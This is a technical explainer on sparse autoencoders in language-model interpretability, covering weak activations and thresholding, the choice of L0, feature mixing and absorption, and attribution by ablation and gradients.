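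Adjusting the activations of ReLU SAEs made them larger on average, as expected from shrinkage. The adjustments for TopK SAEs were smaller, and increases were about as common as decreases. The adjusted values improved reconstruction and cross-entropy for both designs, but only partly closed the gap between ReLU and TopK.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their Gated SAE experiments. They took a ReLU SAE trained on a one-layer language model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for the size of each feature's activation. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. The L1 penalty therefore shrinks activations and also leads training to worse directions, which correcting the activation sizes afterward cannot repair.

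Some evidence also suggests that TopK produces fewer activations without a clear cause. Gao and colleagues used an automated method that builds a token pattern from up to 16 texts on which a feature is active, with wildcards where a token doesn't matter. They measured the share of the feature's other activations that fit the pattern, which was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU SAEs with the same width and a similar L0. The share of pattern matches on which the feature was active was only slightly lower for TopK. Because the patterns are very simple, some of the activations they failed to explain may have had a more abstract cause.

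### Removing small activations after training

If the small activations of a ReLU SAE were useless, we could remove them after training and lower L0 without making the SAE worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that such pruning would recover some of the advantage of Gated SAEs. An informal 2024 experiment tested pruning on SAEs trained on the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M-deduped, a small open language model with 70 million parameters.

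In the experiments, a feature's strong activations usually made sense, but its weakest ones usually didn't. One feature was active mostly on apostrophes, and removing it made the model worse at predicting the "s" that often follows. Its somewhat weaker activations were on similar tokens, but its weakest were on a large number of unrelated ones. The same pattern appeared among the features active on a single token. If 20 features were active, roughly the five most active made sense, and the other 15 made less and less sense as their activations got weaker.

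One study compared four rules for removing the lowest activations. The simplest rule, setting every activation below a single global threshold to zero, worked better than using a separate threshold for each feature, even though some features have activations about ten times as large as others. The global threshold halved L0 and raised cross-entropy by about 0.08 nats, meaning the model's probability for the actual next token fell by about 8% on average.

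Reconstruction error rose as the predictions got worse, and the experimenters concluded that low activations matter about equally for reconstruction and prediction. If the weak activations had only been fitting noise, removing them should have made the reconstruction worse without affecting the predictions. The results were similar for SAEs trained with different L1 penalties, and therefore with different starting values of L0.

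One reader of the write-up asked why cross-entropy was above 5 nats everywhere, which seemed high even for a small model. The experimenters had trained the SAEs on one text dataset, the Pile, and evaluated them on another, OpenWebText. They repeated the evaluation on the Pile and got similar results, with lower cross-entropy except at the low end of L0. They didn't redo the comparison of the four rules on the Pile, and that comparison also used a different SAE from the other tests, so the evidence that a global threshold works best is weaker than the evidence for the main result.

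Applying a global threshold turns off the same features as lowering the encoder bias by the same amount, but lowering the bias also shrinks every feature that stays on. For example, a threshold of 0.1 leaves an activation of 0.2 unchanged, while lowering the bias by 0.1 reduces it to 0.1. A stronger L1 penalty has the same side effect.

#### A penalty on the square root

The same write-up also tested discouraging small activations during training by penalizing the square root of each activation instead of the activation itself. In the one-feature example, the loss is then $(x - a)^2 + \lambda\sqrt{a}$. The penalty rises very steeply near zero and flattens as $a$ grows, so it removes small activations while barely shrinking large ones. With $\lambda = 1$, the best activation is zero for every input below about 0.94, the smallest nonzero activation is about 0.63, and an input of 10 shrinks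 only to 9.92. This is close to what the count penalty does, but the square root has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

But a real SAE with this penalty still has a ReLU encoder, whose output can't jump from zero to 0.63. Any pre-activation slightly above zero gives a small activation. In the experiment, the median nonzero activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43, so the tail of small activations became less prominent but didn't disappear.

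The square-root penalty gave a lower L0 than L1 at the same cross-entropy over most of the range, but did worse at an L0 of around 15. The most obvious improvement was in the length of the reconstructed vectors, which is consistent with strong activations shrinking less. Taking the square root twice made the results worse. The penalty also produced more features that were almost never active, which are often hard to interpret.

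#### Changing the cutoff on larger SAEs

Gao and colleagues ran a more systematic version of the removal test. After training SAEs, they replaced the activation function with a TopK that kept only the $k'$ largest activations, and they varied $k'$. For ReLU SAEs, reconstruction kept improving as $k'$ grew until the code included every positive activation. So even the weakest activations made the reconstruction more accurate on average.

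TopK SAEs behaved this way only up to about the $k$ used in training. The error still fell when $k'$ was slightly above $k$, but it became much worse at larger values, although cross-entropy worsened less. The extra features also had positive pre-activations, but training had never used them at those sizes and so had not fitted them to the reconstruction. Whether a small value is useful therefore depends on whether the SAE had to use similar values in training. Adding a second loss term for the reconstruction with $4k$ features, at one-eighth of the weight, fixed the problem but slightly increased the error at $k$.

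They found that it was sometimes better to reach a given L0 with a ReLU SAE by training with a weak L1 penalty and then cutting the small activations than by training with a stronger penalty. The weak penalty shrinks activations less but leaves a longer tail of small ones, which the cut shortens without shrinking the remaining activations. The small activations in such an SAE carry some information, but less than the stronger penalty would have destroyed.

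### When many small activations add up

The long tail of weakly active features may do little of importance besides inflate L0, in which case an effective count such as the participation ratio describes the code better. But these features may also carry a good deal of information together, even if each carries very little. In that case an effective count is misleading because it nearly ignores them.

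Geometry decides much of this. Removing a set of features takes the vector $\mathbf{v} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ out of the reconstruction. If the reconstruction was perfect before, the new squared error is the squared length of $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 = \sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i f_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

With decoder directions of length one, removing the 45 activations of 0.1 gives an error of 45 × 0.01 = 0.45 if the directions are all at right angles, because the second sum is then zero. If all 45 features share one direction, their contributions add up to a vector of length 4.5, and the error is 4.5² = 20.25. Removing one of the strong features, with an activation of 10, gives an error of 100. The participation ratio is 5.9 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the directions.

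If every pair of directions has a dot product of $c$, the error is 0.45 + 19.8$c$, so even a slight alignment of $c$ = 0.023 is enough to double it. Dot products that are positive as often as negative would largely cancel in the sum, but weak features on the same token may well be slightly aligned. If one strong concept activates many of them through interference, and their decoder directions resemble their encoder rows, each contribution includes a little of that concept's direction.

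Shrinkage increases the error caused by removing weak activations. An activation of 0.1 that began as an input of 0.6 already leaves a squared error of 0.25, and removing it raises the error to 0.36. This increase of 0.11 is eleven times the 0.01 expected from the activation's size alone. With 45 such features at right angles, removing them all adds 4.95 to the squared error instead of 0.45. A weak activation in an L1-trained SAE can therefore represent much more of the original vector than its size indicates, which may partly explain why thresholding hurt the reconstruction in Pythia.

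Squared error doesn't measure an activation's effect on the model's predictions, and even one small activation can have a large effect. In the Pythia experiment, which did measure predictions, half of the active features on a typical token together improved them by about 0.08 nats. Most of those features can't have mattered much individually, but as a group they weren't noise. The experiment covered only one layer of one very small model.

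### What weak activations respond to

An activation can improve the reconstruction without meaning anything a person would recognize. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied how a feature's meaning changes with its activation strength. They trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, using ReLU and an L1 penalty, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and that upper bound is well above the L0 of 10 to 150 typical of recent releases.

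*Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one it studied, to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features with straightforward interpretations. Ratings ran from 0, where the feature's description is irrelevant to the text, to 3, where it cleanly matches the text. Strong activations nearly always fit the description, and weaker ones fit it less well. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same trend in their one-layer model.

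One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations included references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure was strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Not all of the weak activity looks like noise, since the text that weakly activates a feature often has some connection to the text that strongly activates it.

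Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes:

- The model may use strength to express how confident it is that a concept is present.
- The feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas.
- Training may have failed to separate two concepts, or overlapping directions may interfere.
- The researchers' description of the feature may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strength.

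In the first two cases, a small activation correctly measures something small. In the third, it is an error. In the fourth, the activation is fine but the label needs to change. The ratings can't distinguish these cases, because all of them would lower the score.

Templeton and colleagues weren't very concerned about the low scores. They expected very weak activations to mean little, and they argued that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behavior. They had also observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero could make features more specific without substantially increasing reconstruction error. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pythia result, because halving L0 is a drastic cut and a lower threshold would remove only the weakest part of the tail.

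*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response to that paper, accepts that the Golden Gate feature represents the bridge at very high activation strengths but objects to naming the feature after those cases. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones. Judging from the published graph, the response argues that the median token on which the feature is active would be rated "irrelevant" on the paper's own scale. The paper showed examples from evenly spaced activation levels, so the rare strong activations got as much space as the common weak ones. The response suggests labeling each group of examples with its share of all activations.

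It makes a similar objection to the paper's steering experiments, in which the researchers fixed a feature at an artificial value and watched the model's output. Claude began to describe itself as the bridge when they set the Golden Gate feature to ten times its highest observed activation. This result is good evidence about the feature's direction, but an experiment at a tenth of the highest activation would have shown more about what the feature usually does.

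Whether the label is misleading depends partly on how we count activations. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, ten of them about the bridge with an activation of 10 and the other 90 about something else with an activation of 0.5. The label fits only 10% of the activations, but those make up 69% of the total activation (100 of 145). In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed weighting activations by size in this way, arguing that removing small activations affects cross-entropy less than removing large ones.

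The critic suggested hiding every activation below about half of a feature's maximum, so that people reading the code see only features whose labels they can trust. That would make a list of active features much easier to read, but it wouldn't be safe for tracing how the model computes something, as the same reader had pointed out. For example, if a later feature combines the Golden Gate feature with one for positive sentiment, someone who has studied only strong activations can explain the later feature when the Golden Gate feature is strong, but not when weak activations of both features produce it.

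## Whether a lower L0 means cleaner features

Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually plot reconstruction error against L0 for each design and rank the designs by their error at the same L0. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three other designs this way, using dictionaries of 32,768 features. *ClasSAE* (2026) makes the same comparison in a table of SAEs tuned to an L0 of about 380. A JumpReLU SAE ranks first, with a reconstruction that explains 98.6% of the variance. The table also includes a design whose L0 is set automatically. It explains 99.1% of the variance, but its L0 is 1,184, so the paper leaves it out of the ranking.

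Such comparisons treat the choice of L0 as a preference between lower error and a shorter list of features, with any fairly low value as valid as any other. This is reasonable only if lowering L0 doesn't make the features themselves worse.

### The case for a low L0

A low L0 leaves fewer features to read for each token, and there is some evidence that the features are also simpler. When Gao and colleagues described features by token patterns, the patterns generally fit best in SAEs with many features but few active at once. They then replaced each feature's activation with the value its pattern predicted and ran the rest of GPT-2 Small on the result. SAEs with more features and a lower L0 again did better. The best one predicted text better than a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token, but its patterns still missed most of what the original reconstruction preserved.

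Judging features by how well token patterns fit them favors features that respond to particular words, and a wide dictionary with a low L0 can have many of these. In the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature would reconstruct everything without explaining any of it. A very high L0 can also produce features that are easy to describe. In a dictionary of 2,048 features with 512 active, many features fired on so many tokens that a trivial pattern fit them.

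In another test, Gao and colleagues checked whether SAEs had learned concepts that a good dictionary should plausibly contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each of 61 data sets with yes-or-no labels, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each feature's pre-activation alone and kept the best feature's score. As they raised $k$, the average score on GPT-2 Small first improved and then got worse. It was poor at $k = 512$, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the activation.

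At low L0 values, raising L0 made the token patterns fit worse but gave features that matched the chosen concepts better. The probe scores are noisy, and they depend on the researchers' guesses about which concepts a model represents, because nobody has a complete list of GPT-2's concepts to compare a dictionary with.

### Mixed features in toy models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this problem by building toy models in which they chose the concepts. Each activation is a sum of known concept directions, all at right angles to each other. The true L0 is the average number of concepts present per input.

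Their smallest model has five concepts in a 20-dimensional space. Each concept is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. One concept, A, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly.

They then set L0 to 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0 over a batch. This SAE started from the correct five directions, but training moved it away from them. The features for the other four concepts each gained some of A's direction but none of each other's. When A instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four features gained a negative amount of A's direction. With no correlation, the features did not mix. The mixing grew as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the features barely resembled the concepts.

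Negative mixing is a particular worry for language, where most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature with a negative Harry Potter component. Amplifying that feature to steer a model would also push the model away from Harry Potter, an effect unrelated to poetry.

The larger model has 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with frequencies that fall evenly from 34.5% to 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give its true L0 as 11. (The stated frequencies add up to only 9.9, so the method for making concepts correlate presumably also makes them a little more common.) They trained SAEs with 50 features at three values of L0:

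- At 11, the SAE learned every concept correctly.
- At 5, every feature was a mixture, and the features for the most common concepts were the worst.
- At 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct.

When L0 is too low, mixed features reconstruct the activations better than correct ones do. An L0 that is too high also does damage, because when more features are allowed to be active than there are concepts present, many dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, and training can end at any of them.

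### Why the correct dictionary has a larger error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this advantage on 100,000 inputs from the larger model. They built an SAE with exactly the right 50 directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed features.

The correct dictionary has to leave out about six of the 11 concepts on a typical input, and each missing concept adds its squared size to the error. The concepts have sizes around 1 and the SAE drops the smallest ones first, so we would expect an error somewhat below 6. A mixed feature reduces this error by adding a little of the concepts that usually occur with its main concept.

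In one case from their proof, only one feature may be active at a time. Concept A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Both have size 1. A feature that points exactly along A makes no error when A is alone but misses B completely when both are present, so its average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the feature instead points along 0.6A + 0.4B, the error is 0.308 when A is alone and 0.077 when both are present, and the average falls to 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154.

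In this example, a dictionary with one feature for A alone and another for A and B together would be better than the tilted feature because it would have no error. But neither of its features would represent B as a separate concept.

A second proof covers any number of concepts and explains why training left the correct solution in the experiment with an L0 of 1.8. Suppose the feature for A is active on some inputs where B is present but B's own feature was not selected. Tilting A's feature toward B by an amount $\varepsilon$ recovers part of B on those inputs, which reduces the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The tilt also adds unwanted B on other inputs, but the error from this grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough tilt, the reduction is always larger than the increase. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent can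 reduce the error by moving away from it.

The proof is for a simplified SAE without offsets, in which the helpful tilt is always toward the missing concept. This doesn't quite match the experiments, where uncorrelated concepts didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ probably accounts for the difference. It can supply the average amount of a missing concept on every input, and then a tilt helps only if the concept is missing more often or less often than usual when the feature is active. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports an offset doing this in an SAE with one feature for two independent concepts. The feature learned one concept correctly, and the offset contained 0.2 of the other, which was present on 20% of inputs.

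### What this means for plots of error against L0

In the larger toy model, the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained one at every L0 below 11. A researcher who found a training method that always recovered the correct concepts, and tested it at a low L0, would see a worse curve and reject the method. This problem doesn't apply in the same way at or above the true L0, where the correct dictionary can fully reconstruct the activations. But with a real model, the researcher doesn't know whether a comparison is below the true L0.

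The larger benchmark *SynthSAEBench* shows the same conflict between designs. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time and subtract each feature's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations best of the five designs tested but recovered the concepts poorly. When the researchers put the concepts into fewer dimensions, which made their directions overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed better but their features got worse. Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest, reconstructed poorly but had the best features.

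Correcting L0 late in training may not fix the wrong features an SAE has already learned. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-concept model while gradually moving L0 to 11. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. When the right L0 is unknown, it is therefore safer to start too high.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

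The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing the concepts. If many features contain some of the same concept, their decoder directions should be more alike. The measure is the average similarity over all pairs of features:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\big|$$

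The cosine is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If two otherwise unrelated features of length one each contain 0.3 of a shared concept, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero. Taking the absolute value makes negative mixing count too. In the 50-concept model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the space had only 40 dimensions, which forced the concepts to overlap.

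They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features at various L0 values on two small language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. As a separate check, they used a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks in which a probe may use only a few features. The probe's F1 score combines precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds.

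In Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, which included its minimum, but rose steeply at lower L0. In both models, the steep rise began as L0 fell below about 200, and probing also worked best at an L0 of about 200. At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active features. Two independent measures support this for Gemma at layer 12, where they estimate the right L0 at 200 to 250. There is less evidence for other models. Also, a good probe score shows only that information about a label is easy to find in a few features, not that each feature represents one concept.

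#### Too high and too low at once

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly training activations at layer 12 of Gemma pointed along each decoder direction. A feature that mixes parts of many concepts should overlap moderately, positively or negatively, with almost any activation, so mixing should spread these values widely around zero. The spread was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. A single L0 may still not suit every feature in the dictionary.

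At an L0 of 750, the values around zero were even more tightly packed than at 200, but there was also a large group above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some features had become cleaner while others had become more mixed, because 750 was too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU can correct this by using a separate threshold for each feature, which BatchTopK's single cutoff doesn't allow. This may be why JumpReLU's probe scores held up much better at high L0. The explanation fits the data, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test it by identifying the features in each group.

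#### How far to trust the estimate

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best value. Its minimum can be very broad, and at high L0 it doesn't follow probe performance closely. They recommend using it with other tests. Using the bend instead of the minimum, as they do for Gemma, also requires judgment. They studied only a few layers of small models, and their method requires training a series of SAEs. An automatic version that adjusts L0 during training worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

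The earlier experiments in *Feature Hedging* give a reason to doubt that L0 is the main problem. The researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had mixed in parts of concepts that the new features now represent, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2b, a very low L0 made this shift somewhat larger in BatchTopK SAEs, but the effect was minor compared with that of a narrow dictionary. Some mixing remained even with 65,536 features. The test detects only mixing that new features can reduce, so it could miss concepts that already have their own feature but are also mixed into others because L0 is too low.

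The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 features on the 50-concept model, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present, rather than 11. Even at that L0, the features contained parts of the concepts that had no feature of their own. *SynthSAEBench* has a true L0 of 34, but its recommended SAEs have 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, and an L0 of 25 suited most designs. We would expect a lower L0 to suit a narrow SAE if it can track only some of the concepts present.

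No L0 value gave perfect features on that benchmark. Raising L0 made features miss their concepts less often but also fire more often when the concepts were absent. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while probes trained directly on the activations with the correct labels averaged 0.97.

### Feature absorption

Mixing occurs when too few features are active to reconstruct the activation. An SAE can also lower its L0 without losing any accuracy by combining two concepts into one feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied a case in which one concept always implies another.

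The word "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with a feature for "short" and another for "starts with S" would need both to be active. But if the decoder direction for "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S", the "short" feature supplies both concepts and the "starts with S" feature can stay at zero. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower by one. The specific feature has absorbed the general one, which still appears to represent words starting with S but doesn't activate on "short".

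They reproduced this in a toy model with four concepts, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the concepts were independent, an SAE with an L1 penalty learned all four correctly. They then made one rare concept occur only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The feature for the common concept stopped firing on those inputs, and the feature for the rare concept came to point along both concepts' directions. Mean L0, which equals the sum of the features' firing frequencies, fell from 0.40 to 0.35, although the average number of concepts present was still 0.40. The L1 penalty also fell, because the combined feature has an activation of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ on those inputs, while two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2.

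The "short" example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59 in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier release for the Gemma 2 models. One feature is active on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but stays at zero on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The decoder direction of the "short" feature has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a probe found for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

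To check whether the model used this contribution, the researchers prompted Gemma for the first letter of "short" and ablated the active features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they first removed the probe's direction from that feature, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The answer therefore depended on the feature's small S component, although anyone reading the label would think the feature was only about the word "short".

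*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with a lower L0 or a wider dictionary. A wider dictionary reduces the mixing described in *Feature Hedging* but adds more specific features that can absorb the main one. The measured amount of absorption is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature clearly dominates.

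The first-letter tests also don't support 200 as the best L0. The single features that best identified first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2b and 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower L0, features were precise but missed many cases, and at higher L0 they caught more cases but gave more false positives. The results varied from letter to letter, and the researchers who ran these tests caution against inferring an optimal L0 from them. *Sparse but Wrong* used different SAEs and a different test, in which a probe could use several features and so combine the pieces of a concept split among them.

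### Whether a true L0 exists

All of these toy models contain a fixed list of concepts, each of which has one direction and is either present or absent. If a language model doesn't represent concepts this way, it may have no true L0.

Suppose a model represents the day of the week as one of seven points on a circle. A dictionary with one feature for each day can reconstruct every point exactly with an L0 of 1. A dictionary with four features, pointing up, down, left and right, can also reconstruct every point exactly, but it needs two active features for most days. Neither count is more correct. Researchers have found circular representations like this in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state that their work covers only linear concepts.

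The number of concepts is similarly ambiguous when they form a hierarchy, even if every concept is linear. A token about a golden retriever might contain one concept, or three if "dog" and "animal" count separately. The toy models fix the number by construction, and description length provides a criterion for choosing it, but neither establishes how a language model separates these concepts.

In *SynthSAEBench*, every concept is linear by construction, and the SAEs still fail. Their designs and training must therefore cause at least some of the failures that researchers sometimes blame on nonlinear concepts. This result doesn't show that language models have a true L0, and *SynthSAEBench* lists its assumption of linear directions as a limitation.

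The warning about very low L0 depends less on this assumption than the claim that there is one correct L0 does. Related things occur together in text however a model represents them, and an SAE with too few active features can reduce its reconstruction error by blending them. The poor probe scores at low L0 came from real language models and didn't require assuming how many concepts were present.

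When L0 is 50, a token may therefore contain more or fewer than 50 concepts. It may contain more because one feature can represent several concepts, or fewer because features also fire through interference or split one concept between them. In a TopK SAE, the researcher sets L0 to 50 before training, so it isn't a measurement of the token. Comparing tokens within one BatchTopK or JumpReLU dictionary is more informative because the number of active features can vary with the input. A token with 80 active features probably contains more concepts than a token with one, though not necessarily 80 times as many.

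The closest result to a measured number of concepts comes from JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-concept model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the sparsity penalty widely, and L0 stayed close to 11 over much of the range. They didn't report a similar plateau for a language model.

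## Finding the few features that carry a prediction

To find out which active features a prediction depends on, researchers choose a prompt, ablate the features one at a time, and measure how a score changes. The score is a number that describes the answer they are interested in. It is usually the difference between two logits, the raw values that a language model computes for every possible next token and then converts into probabilities. For the prompt "The parents", the score could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a score of 3 means the model gives "are" about 20 times the probability of "is".

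In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) prefer the logit difference to accuracy because it reveals components with a small but consistent influence. Removing such a component might lower the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.9 on every prompt without changing the model's top answer.

With a score $y$ in place of cross-entropy, the ablation effect of feature $i$ is

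$$e_i = y(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - y(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

As before, a positive value means that the feature was helping. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the prompt, and record the score and all the active features.
2. Ablate one active feature, and record the new score.
3. Do the same for every other active feature, and sort the features by their effects.
4. Keep the top $k$ features, set all the others to zero at once, and measure how much of the score is left.

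Features already at zero don't need a run. L0 therefore determines how many runs the procedure takes, but not how many features matter to the prediction.

### Fifty active features, three of them important

Take the code with five activations of 10 and 45 of 0.1, and suppose that ablation gives these effects:

| Features | Activation of each | Effect of each | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 large | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
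| 3 large | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 small | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 44 small | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Suppose also that the effects are additive and that the score is zero without any features. The full score is then 4.94, which makes the chosen answer about 140 times as likely as the alternative. The two most important features account for 4.0 of this, or 81%, and the top three account for 91%, although L0 is 50. The participation ratio is 3.0 for the effects, compared with 5.9 for the activations.

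Ranking by activation instead would put the five large features first, but three of them contribute nothing, so all five together carry the same 81% as the best two. The feature with an effect of 0.5 is tied with 44 others at an activation of 0.1. If we broke the ties at random, we would need 28 features on average to reach it. An activation threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that removes the other 44 features also removes this one.

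The small feature matters because the score is very sensitive to it. Its activation of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, or 5 per unit of activation, while the two important large features add 0.2 per unit.

The number of important features also depends on how much of the score they must cover. Three features cover 91%, but reaching 95% takes 23 and reaching 99% takes 43, because each remaining feature adds only 0.01. A claim that a prediction depends on three features is therefore incomplete without the share of the score they cover.

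### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of features is necessary if removing it eliminates most of the score, and sufficient if keeping only that set preserves most of the score. In the example, removing the top three features leaves 0.44, and keeping only those three leaves 4.5. The two tests agree because the features' effects add up. In a real model, one feature can compensate for the loss of another or cancel its effect, so the tests can disagree and researchers need both.

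Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put both on one scale. Let $y(M)$ be the score of the full model, $y(C)$ the score after ablating everything outside the set $C$, and $y(\varnothing)$ the score after ablating everything. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{y(C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the set is sufficient to reproduce the full score, and 0 means it does no better than an empty set. To test necessity, Marks and colleagues apply the same formula to everything outside $C$ and call the result completeness. The ideal completeness is 0, because the rest of the model should fail without the set.

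These tests use mean-ablation, which replaces a feature's activation with its average over the data set, at the same position in the sentence, instead of setting it to zero. This removes only what distinguishes one sentence from the others, so it can give very different results from zero-ablation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on every sentence in the data set because it responds to the shared template. Setting it to zero might ruin the prediction, but replacing 10 with the average of 10 changes nothing.

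Both tests can also evaluate a whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". On average, the right name's logit was about 3.3 higher than the repeated name's, which makes the right name about 27 times as likely. To test sufficiency, they replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads with SAE reconstructions and measured what fraction of the 3.3 difference remained.

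To test whether the reconstruction was necessary, they removed it and left the average activation plus the SAE's error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The score should fall as far as it does with the average alone. If it falls less, the error contains information about the names that no feature in the dictionary represents, and ranking the features can't reveal that information.

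### Attribution as a first-order estimate

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token, so a 20-token prompt with an L0 of 50 requires 1,000 runs. Attribution uses gradients to estimate all 1,000 effects from one forward pass and one backward pass.

The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. Let $\nabla y$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the reconstructed activation. Removing feature $i$ shifts that activation by $-f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, so

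$$y(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i) \approx y(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla y$$

Substituting this into the definition of the ablation effect gives

$$e_i \approx f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla y) = f_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

Attribution is therefore a feature's activation times the score's sensitivity to that activation. All features on a token share the same $\nabla y$, so each additional feature requires only one dot product. In the worked example, the important large features have an attribution of 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, and the important small one has 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The three unused large features have an attribution of zero despite their activations of 10.

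These estimates are exact only if the score changes linearly as the activation falls to zero. Suppose the score rises by 0.4 per unit of activation up to 5, then stays flat. At an activation of 10, the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, but removing the feature lowers the score by 2.0.

Integrated gradients correct much of this error by averaging the slope at several points along the way. Marks and colleagues use ten points, which here would be the whole-number activations from 0 to 9. The slope is 0.4 at five of them and zero at the other five, so the average is 0.2, and multiplying by 10 gives the correct effect of 2.0. Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were significantly better there but required more backward passes.

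Attribution also works with pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The researcher replaces a feature's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other, instead of removing the feature, and estimates the effect by multiplying the slope by the difference between the two activations. A feature that is equally active on both prompts gets a score of zero, however much it contributes to both answers.

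### Activation and effect in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues compared feature rankings by activation, attribution and ablation in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using their SAE with about 1 million features. One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They measured the logit of the answer, "Sacramento", against the logit of "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among capitals that are a single token. They ablated every active feature at every position.

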